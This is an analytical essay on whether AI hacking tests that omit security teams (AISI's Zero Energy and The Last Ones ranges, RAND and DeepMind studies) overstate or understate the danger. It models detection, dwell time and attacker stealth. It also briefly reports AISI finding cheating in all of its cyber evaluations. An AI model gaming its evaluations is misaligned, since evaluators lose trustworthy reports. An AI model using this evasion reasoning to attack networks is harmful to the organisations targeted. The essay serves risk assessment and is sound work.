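# Does leaving defenders out of AI hacking tests overstate or understate the danger?

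## What AI hacking tests measure and what they leave out

To test whether AI models can break into computer networks, AI developers and government institutes let the models attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Most cyber ranges have no security team monitoring or responding to the attack. People who work with the results disagree about whether this omission makes AI hacking look more or less dangerous than it is.

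One result from December 2026 supports both the view that these tests overstate the danger and the view that they understate it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many that real companies run.

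### Puzzles and ranges

The older kind of test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), which human hackers also play as a competition. The model has to exploit a weakness in a server to read a line of text stored there, called the flag, and a program checks whether the model's answer matches. Ghanem (2025) said in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about how the institute builds its tests, that CTFs are trivial to grade and that public ones allow comparison with humans, because hundreds of people may have tried them and there are records of how long the first solver took. But people also publish their solutions, which a model may have read in training. CTFs are also scored all or nothing, so evaluators who want to see partial progress break the task into checkpoints, or have another program read the log of the run and report where the model got stuck.

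Many of these puzzles are now too easy for strong models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTFs, which no model could solve before April 2025. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that Mythos was the first model to finish every task in CyBench, a benchmark of such puzzles.

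Ghanem's main complaint about CTFs was that they differ from real company networks, not that they are easy. A typical CTF has a handful of Linux machines on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other and a quick scan finds them all. A company network has internal barriers, dead ends and Windows computers, and much of the work of attacking it is tedious searching that no organizer would put in a competition. He said that CTFs with good monitoring are very hard to find, and that whether a model can avoid getting caught is "probably the first thing" he would want to check.

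AISI tests models on ranges, which it describes as expert-built networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that form a chain of attack steps, starting once the attacker has access to the network. In a typical run, evaluators give the model a goal and a starting machine. For Zero Energy, the range in the December result, that machine ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026). Software passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the output to the model, which reads it and picks the next command. The run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

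AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also shows progress by milestone, and the ninth and last milestone is full takeover of the network. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts, a success rate of 30%. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so the success rate alone leaves out a good deal of partial progress.

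Both numbers depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving when it ran out of tokens, and AISI later found that raising the limit changes how capable models seem and how fast the frontier seems to advance. Automatic scores also need checking because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Evaluators also score different things. Zero Energy had one narrow goal, to obtain the scrambled form of a single administrator's password. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) instead scores how far a model gets through seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the network's central account system, once with login credentials and once without. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the AI security testing company Irregular, reports on one suite of complete attack workflows and another of small, well-scoped tasks, which include evasion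 as a category. Good scores on both suites would not by themselves show that a model can stay hidden throughout an attack.

### One intrusion from start to finish

AISI's range tests skip the break-in. Ghanem explained that attackers have plenty of ways to get a first foothold, and that the institute wanted to know what a model can do with one. Following an ordinary (invented) case from the beginning helps show what a defender would add.

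An employee in the accounts department types her password into a fake login page, and an intruder looking for the company's research files uses it to get onto her computer. The computer runs endpoint protection, software that automatically blocks or reports suspicious activity. When the intruder starts a well-known tool that copies passwords out of memory, the software recognises it and stops it within a second, without human involvement. So the intruder writes a new version that the software does not recognise, and it finds the password of a technician who once logged in to fix the printer.

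Next the intruder scans the network for other machines. The endpoint software lets the scan run, but a computer in accounts rarely contacts four hundred machines in a minute, so a monitoring system raises an alert. The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reads an organisation's alerts and responds to them. It may be a false alarm, because a program that takes inventory of the company's computers can look much the same. If an analyst opens it soon, she can check what else that computer has done today, notice that the technician's account logged in at an odd hour, and conclude that somebody is inside. She then contains the intrusion by cutting the computer off from the network, disabling both accounts and looking for other machines the intruder has touched. If she doesn't open the alert until Monday, the intruder may already control the server that manages every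 account in the company, and the research files are gone.

An attacker whose actions set off many alerts is noisy. Noise costs the attacker nothing until somebody reads the alerts. The time between the intruder's entry and its discovery is the dwell time, and discovery does not end the matter, because containment takes time too. So the intruder gets the files whenever

time to reach the goal < dwell time + time to contain.

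An attacker can satisfy that inequality by staying quiet, which lengthens the dwell time, or by working faster. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any team that is monitoring and responding. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports Haigh's warning that attacks like these would be detectable, but that this only helps if the defenders react in time. Whether they do is in dispute. The product chief of ExtraHop, a security vendor, argues in TechRadar's *Rethinking data center defense for AI threats* that security operations centers that sort logs and alerts in batches are now too slow. ExtraHop has an interest in that conclusion, and the article is an opinion piece without measurements.

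On a test range without defenders, a longer attack costs more to run but is no more likely to be caught. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security reports, and the length of the run didn't lower its score. If a security operations center had been monitoring the range, someone might have investigated an alert during those 15 hours.

### Hardened is not the same as monitored

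A complaint that some test "had no defences" can refer to quite different absences, and they don't have the same effect on an attacker.

The network may lack strong configuration, meaning things like recent patches, separate accounts for administrators and walls between departments. Good configuration closes off routes. It works as well at three in the morning as at noon, but it doesn't react to anything the attacker does. The network may lack automated protection, such as the endpoint software that killed the intruder's first tool. That does react, within seconds, to whatever it recognises. Or the network may lack an active defender: a person, a team or an AI agent that watches it and acts against the intruder during the attack. An active defender can put an odd scan and an odd login together, become suspicious, and change the network while the intruder is still in it. (The line between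 automated protection and active defence is blurry in practice, since some products isolate a computer on their own.)

A hardened network has strong configuration and security controls, whether or not anyone is watching it. A monitored network sends alerts to someone who can read and act on them. Zero Energy was hardened but not monitored. It had single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection, but no SOC and no human or AI response to incidents. The Last Ones was weakly configured, unmonitored and without defensive software, which made it a static target, a test network that does not change or respond under attack. These descriptions are easy to confuse, even in careful coverage. Mathur calls Zero Energy a "weakly defended company network", which was AISI's description of The Last Ones.

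The reverse combination also exists. A hospital, for example, could be full of old machines that nobody can patch but have a good security operations center watching them around the clock. A model that is very good at finding attack routes but does little to avoid detection could solve Zero Energy every time, yet defenders could still remove it from the hospital's network within an hour.

Evaluators can also install monitoring software that counts alerts while nobody acts on them. Ghanem wanted defensive tools in ranges partly to measure whether a model triggers alerts. The count is useful to defenders who want to know what an AI attacker looks like on their screens. But AISI pointed out that models on the ranges of April 2026 faced no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. A model has no reason to avoid detection under those conditions, so its alert count may be a poor guide to how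 many alerts it would trigger if it were trying to hide.

Few ranges have realistic defences. Ghanem suggested that the people with the skills to build such defences are busy protecting real systems. Many of the ranges on the market exist to train humans, and those tend to limit the attacker to the weakness being taught. The way a range is hosted can also rule out a defence. Ghanem said that AISI runs a range as a set of virtual machines inside a larger server, and that Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off on the Zero Energy range because it worked badly in that setup. In April the institute said it would go on to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

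A range differs from a company in more than its lack of defenders. According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy lacked the real users and clutter of old systems that usually give an attacker more to work with. On the other hand, AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of the models refuse to carry out cyberattacks.

### Four meanings of "danger"

A test overstates danger when its estimate is above the true value of the quantity being estimated and understates it when the estimate is below, so either claim needs to specify the quantity. At least four quantities are in use, and Haigh's two remarks about Zero Energy are compatible because they concern different ones.

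When he said that the result was no evidence of a model evading a capable security team, he was talking about the chance of success against one monitored target. A bank with a night shift in its security operations center wants to know that chance. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI stressed that its results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. That is reasonable as a claim about skill, since a bigger budget or better tools might get more out of the same model. But it doesn't put a minimum on the bank's risk, because the bank's analysts might catch a model that ran undisturbed on AISI's range for 15 hours.

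His remark that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one bears on how many organisations attackers compromise. The total is the number of attempts times the share that succeed, so even a low success rate can produce many victims. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, and if one in fifty worked, the attacker would be inside twenty organisations. That price is a lower bound for a real campaign at those rates, because it leaves out getting the first foothold and obtaining a model without safeguards. The number of victims depends largely on how many organisations have networks like the simulated one. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* treats active defenders as something most real targets would probably have. Judging by the security habits the NCSC usually finds, however, Haigh said it was possible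 and "perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks without any human help, Help Net Security reports. In its forecast of the AI threat to 2027, the NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

A success rate is an average over runs on one network, so it is a poor guide to the worst single outcome. One intrusion at a company that runs a power grid could do more harm than a thousand at small firms, and the risk of that intrusion depends on how well that particular company guards itself. Important systems are not always well guarded. The NCSC's forecast singles out operational technology (the computers that run physical machinery) with lower levels of security as a place where the threat to critical infrastructure will grow.

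The last quantity is the trend, or how quickly models are getting better at hacking. If leaving out defenders raised every model's success rate by the same proportion, the rates would be too high but their growth would still be measured correctly. The trend could be wrong if newer models are harder or easier to detect than older ones, because a range without a defender can't measure that difference. A range can also become too easy for success rates to show further improvement. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, so the success rate cannot separate the two newer models, although the later one was much faster and cheaper. AISI had warned in April that environments without defences would no longer be hard enough to tell the strongest models apart or to "assess trends".

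## Results from networks where nobody is watching

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI gave its April warning in the post that announced the first full completion of The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, while the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

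With only ten attempts, luck alone would produce a gap that wide in roughly one comparison out of four if the two checkpoints were equally good. Cooling Tower, a second AISI range that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, gives another reason to think the improvement was real. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April, but the newer checkpoint did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI did not conclude from the April failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial machinery, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

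Some arithmetic helps with reading success rates on long attacks like these. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard, and that a model gets through each one with probability q, regardless of how the others went. Then

chance of finishing = q³².

A model that finishes 30% of the time has q = 0.963, and one that finishes 60% of the time has q = 0.984. So the success rate doubles when the failure rate per step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%. Assuming the same q for every step is crude. It predicts that a model with a 30% success rate would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22, which suggests that the real attempts tended to get stuck late in the chain. Still, in any long attack where one failure ends the run, a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the success rate.

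AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself, once given access to the network. It couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, and it said the missing defences made its ranges easier targets than many real networks. The April post reports steps and tokens but no alert counts, so readers can't work out how many of those ten attempts an attentive security team might have stopped.

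### How much skill the attacker needs

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and specialists ran AISI's tests. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) looked at what an unskilled person could do with models that anyone can buy. The paper, written for the American research organisation RAND, builds on an earlier RAND study, and the two are easy to confuse.

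In the earlier study, RAND gave capture-the-flag challenges to novices and to people with technical backgrounds, a few of them in cybersecurity. They had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to how well participants did, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

In the new study, the researchers gave the same challenges to AI agents. They ran Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. The researchers wrote simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

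So the people who used the agents were researchers acting as novices would. The claim about real novices is an inference, though a fairly safe one when the human contributes so little. A bigger problem for the comparison is that two things changed between the studies. The models were newer, and they carried out the attack themselves where the chatbots had only advised a person. RAND's numbers can't separate the two effects. (An attacker gets both at once and may not care.)

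One of the agents also saved time and money by using progress another model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues warn that if a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next AI attacker could continue where the last one stopped. The target in this test was static, but an active defender who had dealt with the first intrusion would have removed the shortcut before the second agent arrived.

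The RAND researchers partly agree with both sides of the dispute about missing defenders. They think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. A hacking puzzle with no defender is a decent stand-in for an old server that everyone has forgotten.

But they also want future tests to include active defenders, because current models are close to the maximum score on the easier tests and because AI may be strengthening defenders too. Tests with only an attacker would measure improvements in attack but not in defense, so their results could show danger rising for years even if defenders were keeping pace.

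They admit that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. This makes it hard to compare models. If one laboratory reports that a model beat its defenders 40% of the time and another reports 20% for a second model, the difference may come from the models or from the defenders. Models are easier to compare on an undefended range because it stays the same from one model to the next.

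### Running out of failures

AISI and RAND both rely on the argument that the tests are nearly saturated. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models finish every run, so a better model couldn't score any higher.

AISI's shorter hacking tasks became too easy for some models before its ranges did. AISI uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with a given reliability, such as 80%. The estimate requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and by May 2026 AISI was short of them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on its longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security reports that without the limit, the success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a reliable horizon.

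Leaving defenders out makes trends especially hard to measure. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of AI models on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the revised trend by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It added that the evidence did not show how such capabilities would perform against defended company systems.

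AISI's remedy, in April, was to move to hardened and defended ranges, but either change on its own could bring the failures back.

A test can also be very hard without including a security team. Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a suite in which models try to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. The suite can therefore still distinguish between strong models and measure further improvement.

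Saturation is therefore a good reason to make tests harder, but only a partial reason to add defenders. A better reason is that without them, an evaluator could make the way in much harder to find and still learn nothing about whether the model would get caught.

### Zero Energy

AISI next spent five months designing, building and securing a hardened network called Zero Energy. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped with this work, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit a path through a company network that its designers had threat-modelled (considered how someone might attack it) and submitted to a security review.

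AISI planted a vulnerable route in its earlier ranges for the models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy and knew of no way through. A success there shows that the network had a usable weakness and that the model could exploit it, but if every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable weakness.

The network had three separate Active Directory forests, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it with its own administrators. One forest was for the corporate side, one for management, and one for research and development. This separation is meant to stop an intruder who takes over the office accounts from also getting the research computers. The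 models started without a login for any of the forests and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest. AISI told them this goal but gave them no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

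Most headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, not AI with human attackers.

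The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget. AISI was also struck that the models treated the network as a research problem, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, the top level of the company's scale for dangerous hacking ability.

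GPT-6.2 Astra won twelve times in a row, but that doesn't prove it always wins, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. Still, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to luck.

The change may be less abrupt than it looks, though. A success rate doesn't count partial progress, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have been close. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Zero Energy also required a long chain of successes, so, as with The Last Ones, a moderate improvement at each step could take a model from rarely finishing to nearly always finishing.

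Hardening brought back the failures that AISI needed with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with the two Astra models. The newer Astra model's median run was a little over a third as long as its predecessor's. On a monitored network, all else being equal, the security team would therefore have a little over a third as long to notice and contain the intrusion. The newer model could be considerably more dangerous to a company with a security team, yet the success rate shows no progress between the two. To that extent, leaving out defenders understates the trend in danger.

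### Which way the caveats point

AISI published a long list of caveats with the result. Some are reasons it may overstate the danger, others are reasons it may understate it, and some could be either, depending on the real network being considered.

The attack was easier because there were no responders, although the models still had to get past automated endpoint protection. A security team would have had up to 15 hours to act in the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, and about five in the fastest. The actual time was probably shorter, because a model building a tool on its own machine does little that defenders can see.

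It also helped the attacker that a larger set of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, was off. Those protections might have stopped the model, or they might only have delayed it by a few hours while it looked for another route. The published runs don't show which.

The patches were also out of date. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, on systems running updates from before September 2026. The test was too easy to represent a company that installs fixes within hours, as the NCSC advises, but about right for one that installs them every few months.

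AISI had meant the models to start outside the network and take over some outward-facing machines first, but a configuration error let them reach protected internal services from the beginning. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", security testers' term for starting as if an attacker already had a foothold.

This makes Zero Energy poor evidence about breaking in from outside, but weakens it less as evidence about what happens afterwards. The models still had no login credentials. In that respect, their accidental starting position was worse than that of many real intruders, who get a working account when an employee types her password into a fake page. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

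The narrow goal also made the test easier. A thief with the administrator's secret would still have to find the valuable files and get them out, and a spy might want to stay for months, which would give a security team more chances to catch them. Thesis9 notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

On the other hand, AISI said that the models could do better with improved scaffolding (software that passes on a model's commands and helps it keep track of its work), a bigger budget or a human steering them. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and real criminals have no reason to leave a model to work alone. AISI also kept the models offline throughout, so they presumably couldn't get documentation and ready-made tools that an ordinary attacker could download.

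The two Astra models already had a 100% success rate, so these improvements would have shown up only as faster and cheaper runs, or as successes on a harder network. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they could have turned failures into successes. The limited effort may therefore have distorted the weakest model's score most, and so also distorted the measured gap between generations.

The network's small size could understate or overstate the danger, because a small network offers an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone is monitoring the network. In a large unmonitored company, a model can keep looking until it finds the one machine that everybody forgot, using nothing but more tokens. If the company is monitored, the same search sets off alerts, so the extra machines might help the defenders.

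Zero Energy also had no cloud services, and AISI says that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. The test didn't measure how well a model would do against a network with cloud services, so it can't show whether leaving them out made the task easier or harder.

None of the listed caveats comes with a number, so nobody can use them to calculate a corrected success rate to replace the 100%. AISI can easily check the starting position, the Windows protections and the patches by correcting them and running the same models again. If the success rate stayed at 100%, those three caveats would no longer be reasons to doubt it. Adding responders is a bigger change, because the result would then depend on who they were.

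### What the result is a floor for

AISI describes the capabilities it has reported as "a floor, not a ceiling". It reasons that the models' novel behaviour suggests their capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", as quoted by Engadget. The reported capabilities are a minimum only under certain conditions.

Let S(effort, network) be a model's success rate on a given network when somebody puts a given amount of effort into using it, in the form of scaffolding, tokens and human help. Anyone with more resources than AISI could always fall back on AISI's set-up, so

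S(best effort, Zero Energy) ≥ S(AISI's effort, Zero Energy) ≈ 100%.

This is the floor, and it survives the absence of responders because both sides of the inequality concern the same unmonitored network. (It is a floor for Zero Energy as AISI ran it, configuration error included.)

Now put a security team into the network and leave everything else alone. Responders normally take an intruder's access away, so for the same model and the same effort one would expect

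S(AISI's effort, Zero Energy with responders) ≤ S(AISI's effort, Zero Energy).

The success rate on an unmonitored network is an upper limit on what the same set-up would achieve on a monitored copy of that network. When that rate is around 100%, the limit is useless, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

A bank with a security operations centre would like to know how often a well-resourced attacker who has told the model to stay hidden would beat a competent team, which is S(best effort, Zero Energy with responders). Neither inequality limits that number. Compared with AISI's result, extra effort raises it and responders lower it, but neither effect was measured on the range, so it could be 5% or 95%.

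Results from unmonitored networks are "a floor, not a ceiling" for a model's skill at getting through a hardened network, and for its chances against a similar network that nobody monitors. They don't set a floor for the danger to a monitored company. That would require a test in which the model succeeds even with a defender on the test network.

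## How a missing defender changes the estimate

The formula below shows how the number of Zero Energy runs a security team would have stopped depends on how much noise the attacker makes and how well the team keeps up with its alerts. It can also be used to test the arguments that results from tests without defenders understate the danger. The formula is illustrative and half of its inputs are invented, so it can't be used to work out the actual number of runs stopped.

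### A formula with four inputs

Let s be an AI system's success rate on a static target, and n the number of steps in the attack. Let a be the chance that a step raises an alert, and r the chance that someone acts on that alert in time, which means reading it, understanding it and throwing the intruder out before the attack reaches its goal. Each step then ends the attack with probability ar, and

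success on a monitored network = s(1 − ar)ⁿ.

Two of the inputs come from The Last Ones, which has 32 steps (n = 32). The newer Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts (s = 0.6). The value of a is a guess. At a = 0.1, a complete attack raises about three alerts.

If the SOC acts in time on half of its alerts (r = 0.5), the attacker gets past each step with probability 0.95. Since 0.95³² is about 0.19, the success rate falls from 60% to about 12%. If the SOC is overworked and acts in time on one alert in twenty (r = 0.05), the success rate is about 51%. If nobody reads the alerts, it stays at 60%.

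A very weak SOC is hardly better than none, but a mediocre one makes a large difference. A team that acts in time on about one alert in five would halve the attacker's success rate, because the attacker has to get past the team at every one of the 32 steps. In the formula, a and r appear only as a product, so a quiet attacker facing a good team can succeed as often as a noisy one facing a bad team. An evaluator can't distinguish the two cases from the success rate alone.

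Attackers meet all kinds of networks. Suppose that 20% of organisations are well monitored (r = 0.5), 30% have overloaded teams (r = 0.05) and 50% have nobody watching. Then

average success = 0.2 × 12% + 0.3 × 51% + 0.5 × 60% ≈ 48%.

The 60% figure from the undefended test is about a quarter too high for this invented population overall, and about five times too high for the well-monitored fifth. The same test result can therefore be a decent estimate for a country but a terrible one for a bank, though the real shares would have to come from field data.

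### Where independence fails

The formula multiplies the same factor 32 times, which assumes the chance of getting caught at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others.

Researchers have debated a very similar assumption about how AI agents fail at long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent fails at a roughly constant rate for each minute the task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. He offered this partly as a baseline for measuring deviations, and by 2026 he had concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data can't show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the attempts that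 last longer are mostly on easy ones. The measured failure rate would therefore decline even if the rate were constant within each task.

Security teams differ too, and this changes the numbers a lot. Suppose a SOC acts on every alert by day and on none at night, and that each attack falls entirely in one or the other. On average it acts on half of its alerts, just like the team with r = 0.5. But daytime attacks succeed about 2% of the time and night attacks 60%, which averages to 31% rather than 12%. (An attack has to be short to fit into one night. Zero Energy's fastest run would, and its median run wouldn't.)

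This kind of variation always raises the attacker's average success rate, because success falls steeply as r rises from zero and then levels off. In the population above, r averages 0.115. The formula gives a success rate of 41% at that value, but the true average is 48%. An evaluator who builds a range around "the average company" would therefore underestimate how often attackers succeed.

The assumption also fails in ways that help the defender. An analyst who has just seen an odd scan will look harder at an odd login, so r rises after the first alert. The number 32 also counts only the steps that the range's designers planned, not every command that the AI system typed, and wrong turns raise alerts too. With 64 chances to raise an alert instead of 32, the chance of success against the good SOC falls from 12% to 2%. However, an intruder who takes over the server that manages every account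 may be able to switch off the monitoring, and then the last steps carry almost no risk of detection.

All of this makes the 12% very rough. It doesn't change the direction of the effect.

### A defender who only stops attacks

As with Zero Energy, the undefended success rate is an upper limit on the monitored one. The limit holds even without assuming independence, because a defender who can only stop attacks can't turn a failed attack into a successful one. It also holds for a mix of well-monitored and neglected networks, because if the success rate on each is at most 60%, so is the average.

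Leaving out such a defender can therefore only raise the measured success rate per attempt. In the experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attackers succeeded in 41–100% of runs on static ranges and in 0–55% of runs against active defenders.

Anyone who says that undefended tests understate the danger must be referring to a different quantity or assuming that the defender does more than stop attacks. There are several such interpretations, and some are better than others.

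### Capability is not risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a capability score covers only part of what a risk assessment needs. The score shows something an attacker could do and gives a little information about how often it would work, but not whether attackers would bother or how much harm would follow. They propose asking whether a tool cuts an attacker's costs, lets the attacker run many operations at once, enables unskilled people to carry out attacks, or helps to evade defences.

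Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study is the use of a chatbot as a hacking assistant. They wrote 100 realistic technical questions and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The chatbots answered at least 90% of the questions, and GPT-4 and Claude got a little over half of them right (Gemini about a third). Despite the high compliance, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without letting an attacker hit many more victims or turning novices into attackers.

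They also point to phishing, which was expected to surge because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, can write fluent scam emails. But the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, perhaps because writing the email was never the hard part. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names.

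In 2025 this argument was mostly a reason for less alarm, but that is less clear now. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that automating the work after a break-in could raise the risk considerably, because it would save labour and let attackers operate at scale. AISI's ranges test that work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also concede that broad testing is useful as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which capability will become a threat. An undefended range is quite a good early warning, but it gives a bad estimate of harm, for reasons that go well beyond the missing security operations centre.

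### More attempts, and cheaper ones

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, turn this sort of reasoning into a product:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

A security team mainly lowers the third factor, while AI could raise all four. With the invented numbers above, a good SOC cuts the success rate to a fifth of what it was, but five times as many attempts would restore the original number of successful attacks. Danger can therefore grow even while the success rate falls.

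Adding even an excellent security team to the test range would not show how many people are going to attack. It would still be a mistake to read the success rate as a forecast of harm.

Attack volume also isn't the main problem in the SaferAI report's estimates. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found that the AI of 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of them. No factor dominated across the nine, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor. The stated reasons included the risk of arrest and a shortage of attack infrastructure. These estimates are weak evidence, because a language model playing five experts produced most of them. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues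 advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Their method suggests a way to account for the missing defender. They start from statistics on past attacks, which already reflect the effect of real defenders, and then ask experts how far an AI system with a given score on two sets of hacking tasks would shift each factor. So they never treat a score from an undefended test as the chance of breaking into a company. But they don't model in detail how defenders would respond to AI attackers, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. If defenders adapt quickly, the estimates are too high.

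Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind base the argument about volume on cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), they argue that the main risk is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. They distinguish between AI helping people carry out attacks that were beyond them and AI helping them carry out familiar attacks faster and in greater numbers.

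Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources needed at each stage to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. They had to assume an attacker of median skill by Google's standards, working without AI. Weaponisation, or building the malicious software, took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, or research on the target, took 19%. Exploiting a weakness took about 10%, installing the software 3%, and keeping a hidden line of communication to it 6%.

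Much of the costly work happens on the attacker's own machines or in public sources, where a SOC can't see it. If AI made weaponisation and reconnaissance free and changed nothing else, the same budget would pay for a little over twice as many attacks, and defenders would have had no chance to reduce that saving. If AI made exploitation, installation and communication free instead, the budget would pay for only about a quarter more attacks. A range that starts with a foothold inside the network leaves out some of the work where AI could save attackers the most, and to that extent it understates the danger.

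But the cost argument also supports the opposite view. Malicious software is expensive partly because it has to evade detection. An AI system can skip that work on a network with no detection, so a run on an undefended range costs less than the same intrusion would at a company that watches for intruders.

### Choosing the weak targets

The average success rate is 48% if attackers pick organisations at random, but many don't. An extortionist who doesn't care which organisation he extorts can look for the half that nobody monitors, where his success rate is 60%.

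In that case the undefended result is accurate for the networks he attacks. It would be too low only if those networks were easier to attack than the range in some other way, such as running older software or leaving administrators' passwords exposed. That seems quite likely for a hardened range like Zero Energy, but the understatement would then come from the range's strong configuration, not from its lack of a defender.

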